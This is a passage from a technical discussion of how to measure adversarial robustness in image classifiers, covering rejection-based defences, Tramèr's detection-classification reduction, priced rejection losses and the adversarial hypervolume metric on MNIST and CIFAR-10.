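The thresholded error treats a rejected attack as a success for the defence. But if a car's vision system rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over, which may be what the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues found that it was easy to make CCAT reject images in this way. On MNIST, it rejected only 1.82% of clean images and was 75.5% robust by the usual measure at a budget of 0.4. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, a change of 0.02 or less could trigger a rejection.

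*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) counts rejected clean images as errors. This stops a classifier from scoring well by rejecting everything, but the classifier is still not penalized for rejecting a perturbed image.

Tramèr also proved that this freedom to reject helps less than it seems to, because a classifier with rejection that is robust on an image up to a distance $\epsilon$ can be converted into one without rejection that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker moves the image by at most $\epsilon/2$ and the classifier with rejection rejects the result. The new classifier then searches within a further $\epsilon/2$ for any point that the classifier with rejection accepts, and uses that point's label. The search must succeed, because the original image is one such point. Every point in the search area lies within $\epsilon$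 of the original image, so any accepted point has the correct label. However, the search is intractable for a large network. A similar construction works in reverse.

This gives a way to check published claims. A CIFAR-10 detector that is 90% robust at 8/255 implies a very slow classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255. The best known classifier trained without extra data was about 79% robust at 4/255. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the state of the art. Later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

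Chen and colleagues went further and gave rejection a price that falls as the perturbation grows. Their total robust loss is a worst-case risk in which an accepted mistake costs 1, a correct answer costs 0, and a rejection at distance $r$ costs $\ell_{\text{rej}}(r)$. The simplest version charges 1 for rejections up to a chosen share of the budget and nothing beyond it. If the share is zero, only rejecting the clean image costs anything, as in Tramèr's definition. If it is the whole budget, a rejection is as bad as a wrong label. These are the losses at the training budgets of 0.3 and 8/255:

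| Data set | Method | Clean image only | Up to 5% of the budget | Up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| MNIST | CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | Adversarial training, consistency check | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
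| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, consistency check | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 |

The MNIST result is more informative. On MNIST, 5% of the budget is almost four steps of an 8-bit pixel value. On CIFAR-10, even 10% of the budget is less than one step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

Chen and colleagues' own method, the consistency check, rejects an image if a short gradient search nearby finds a different label, so it rejects images close to a decision boundary. If every clean image is correctly labelled and at least $0.75\epsilon$ from the boundary, rejecting everything within $0.25\epsilon$ of the boundary leaves all perturbations up to $0.5\epsilon$ correctly labelled and turns every mistake within the budget of $\epsilon$ into a rejection. The method did worse on MNIST when the penalty for rejection fell gradually with distance, because it tends to reject larger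 perturbations that other networks label correctly.

How heavily to penalize a rejection is a judgement about the application. Chen and colleagues suggest counting rejections as errors only within a given fraction of the perturbation budget, and publishing the curve of robust error across all fractions. Users can then apply their own penalties, provided that the penalty never rises with distance from the original input.

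Sournac and colleagues instead require the classifier to answer a minimum share of attacked images, then measure how often those answers are wrong. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, classifiers trained with three strong methods answered only 26%, 23% and 18% of the images when their error rate on the images they answered was held to 5%. They labelled 50% to 55% of all attacked images correctly, so they had to reject at least half of their correct answers to meet the limit. An attack designed to force rejections might reduce the share of images answered further.

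### The area under the margin curve

Adversarial hypervolume needs neither rejection nor a threshold. In *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, Guo and colleagues take the true class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, and replace negative values with zero. They find the lowest value an attacker can cause at each perturbation size and measure the area under the resulting curve. Dividing by the budget puts the area between 0 and 1:

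$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\int_0^\epsilon \min_{\|\delta\|\le z}\,\max\Big(0,\; p_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k\ne y} p_k(x+\delta)\Big)\,dz$$

Suppose two models are tested on the same two images. The table gives the worst margin at four perturbation sizes, and the area is the average of those four margins.

| Model and image | 25% of budget | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first image | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
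| A, second image | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B, first image | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.175 |
| B, second image | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |

Both models have a robust accuracy of 50% at the full budget, but A's mean area is 0.475 and B's is 0.10. A has a larger margin on the first image and classifies the second correctly up to a larger perturbation.

Guo and colleagues use ten perturbation sizes and, as in the example, give each interval the curve's value at its upper end. Because the curve never rises, this understates the area by up to a tenth of the curve's total drop. An attack that misses the worst perturbation raises the estimate.

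They measured several CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, with a max-norm budget of 8/255:

| Network | Robust accuracy | Mean area |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 0.00% | 0.061 |
| ResNet-18, first RobustBench entry | 57.71% | 0.364 |
| ResNet-18, second RobustBench entry | 57.13% | 0.429 |
| ResNet-18, trained by Guo and colleagues | 54.70% | 0.462 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 61.77% | 0.499 |
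| WideResNet-28-10, robustly trained | 72.35% | 0.429 |

The area clearly separates ordinary networks from robust ones. Guo and colleagues say that it generally agrees with robust accuracy, but the two measures rank the three ResNet-18 networks in opposite orders. The network with the highest robust accuracy also has a smaller area than a network more than ten points less accurate.

Rescaling could explain much of this. Multiplying the logits by a number above 1 increases every positive margin in probability and leaves the zeros at zero, so the area can only grow. If model B's logits are multiplied by a very large number, its margins become almost 1 wherever the label is right. Its area rises from 0.10 to about 0.625, above A's original 0.475, although no label has changed. Cross-entropy would increase sharply because B's errors would become much more confident. The hypervolume does not depend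 on how confident an error is, because it counts negative margins as zero.

Guo and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they removed the generated images from their training data. Robust accuracy fell from 54.70% to 40.84%, while the area rose from 0.462 to 0.563. They attributed the rise to overconfidence and concluded that an evaluator needs both measures. Fitting a temperature to each network by cross-entropy before measuring the area would also help.

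As the logits grow without limit, the hypervolume approaches the average share of the perturbation budget over which each image's label stays correct. This equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends as the main tool for evaluating robustness. The area is about 0.875 for model A and 0.625 for model B, so it still distinguishes them, but only by the perturbation sizes at which their labels stay correct.

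### The measures compared

| Measure | Ignores output scale | Needs a threshold | Charges for doubt on correct labels | Can be certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Robust cross-entropy or Brier score | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholded robust error | Mostly, if the threshold is refitted | Yes | No | Yes, by capping every wrong class's probability below the threshold |
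| Total robust loss with priced rejection | Depends on the rejection rule | Yes, and a price | Only if doubt causes a rejection that has a price | Yes, but needs proof against costly rejections too |
| Adversarial hypervolume | No | No | Yes | Yes, from margin floors at several sizes |
| Area under the robust accuracy curve | Yes | No | No | Yes, from certified radii |

When there are three or more classes, rescaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence, so a refitted threshold may accept a different set of images. This order never changes with only two classes.

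Nobody appears to have published certified hypervolumes, but they can be calculated from certified confidence. In the earlier smoothing example, the true class's probability was at least 0.783 at a Euclidean radius of 0.25 and at least 0.611 at 0.50. With two classes, the margin is therefore at least 0.566 at the first radius and 0.222 at the second. For a budget of 0.50 split into two intervals, the certified area is at least 0.394.
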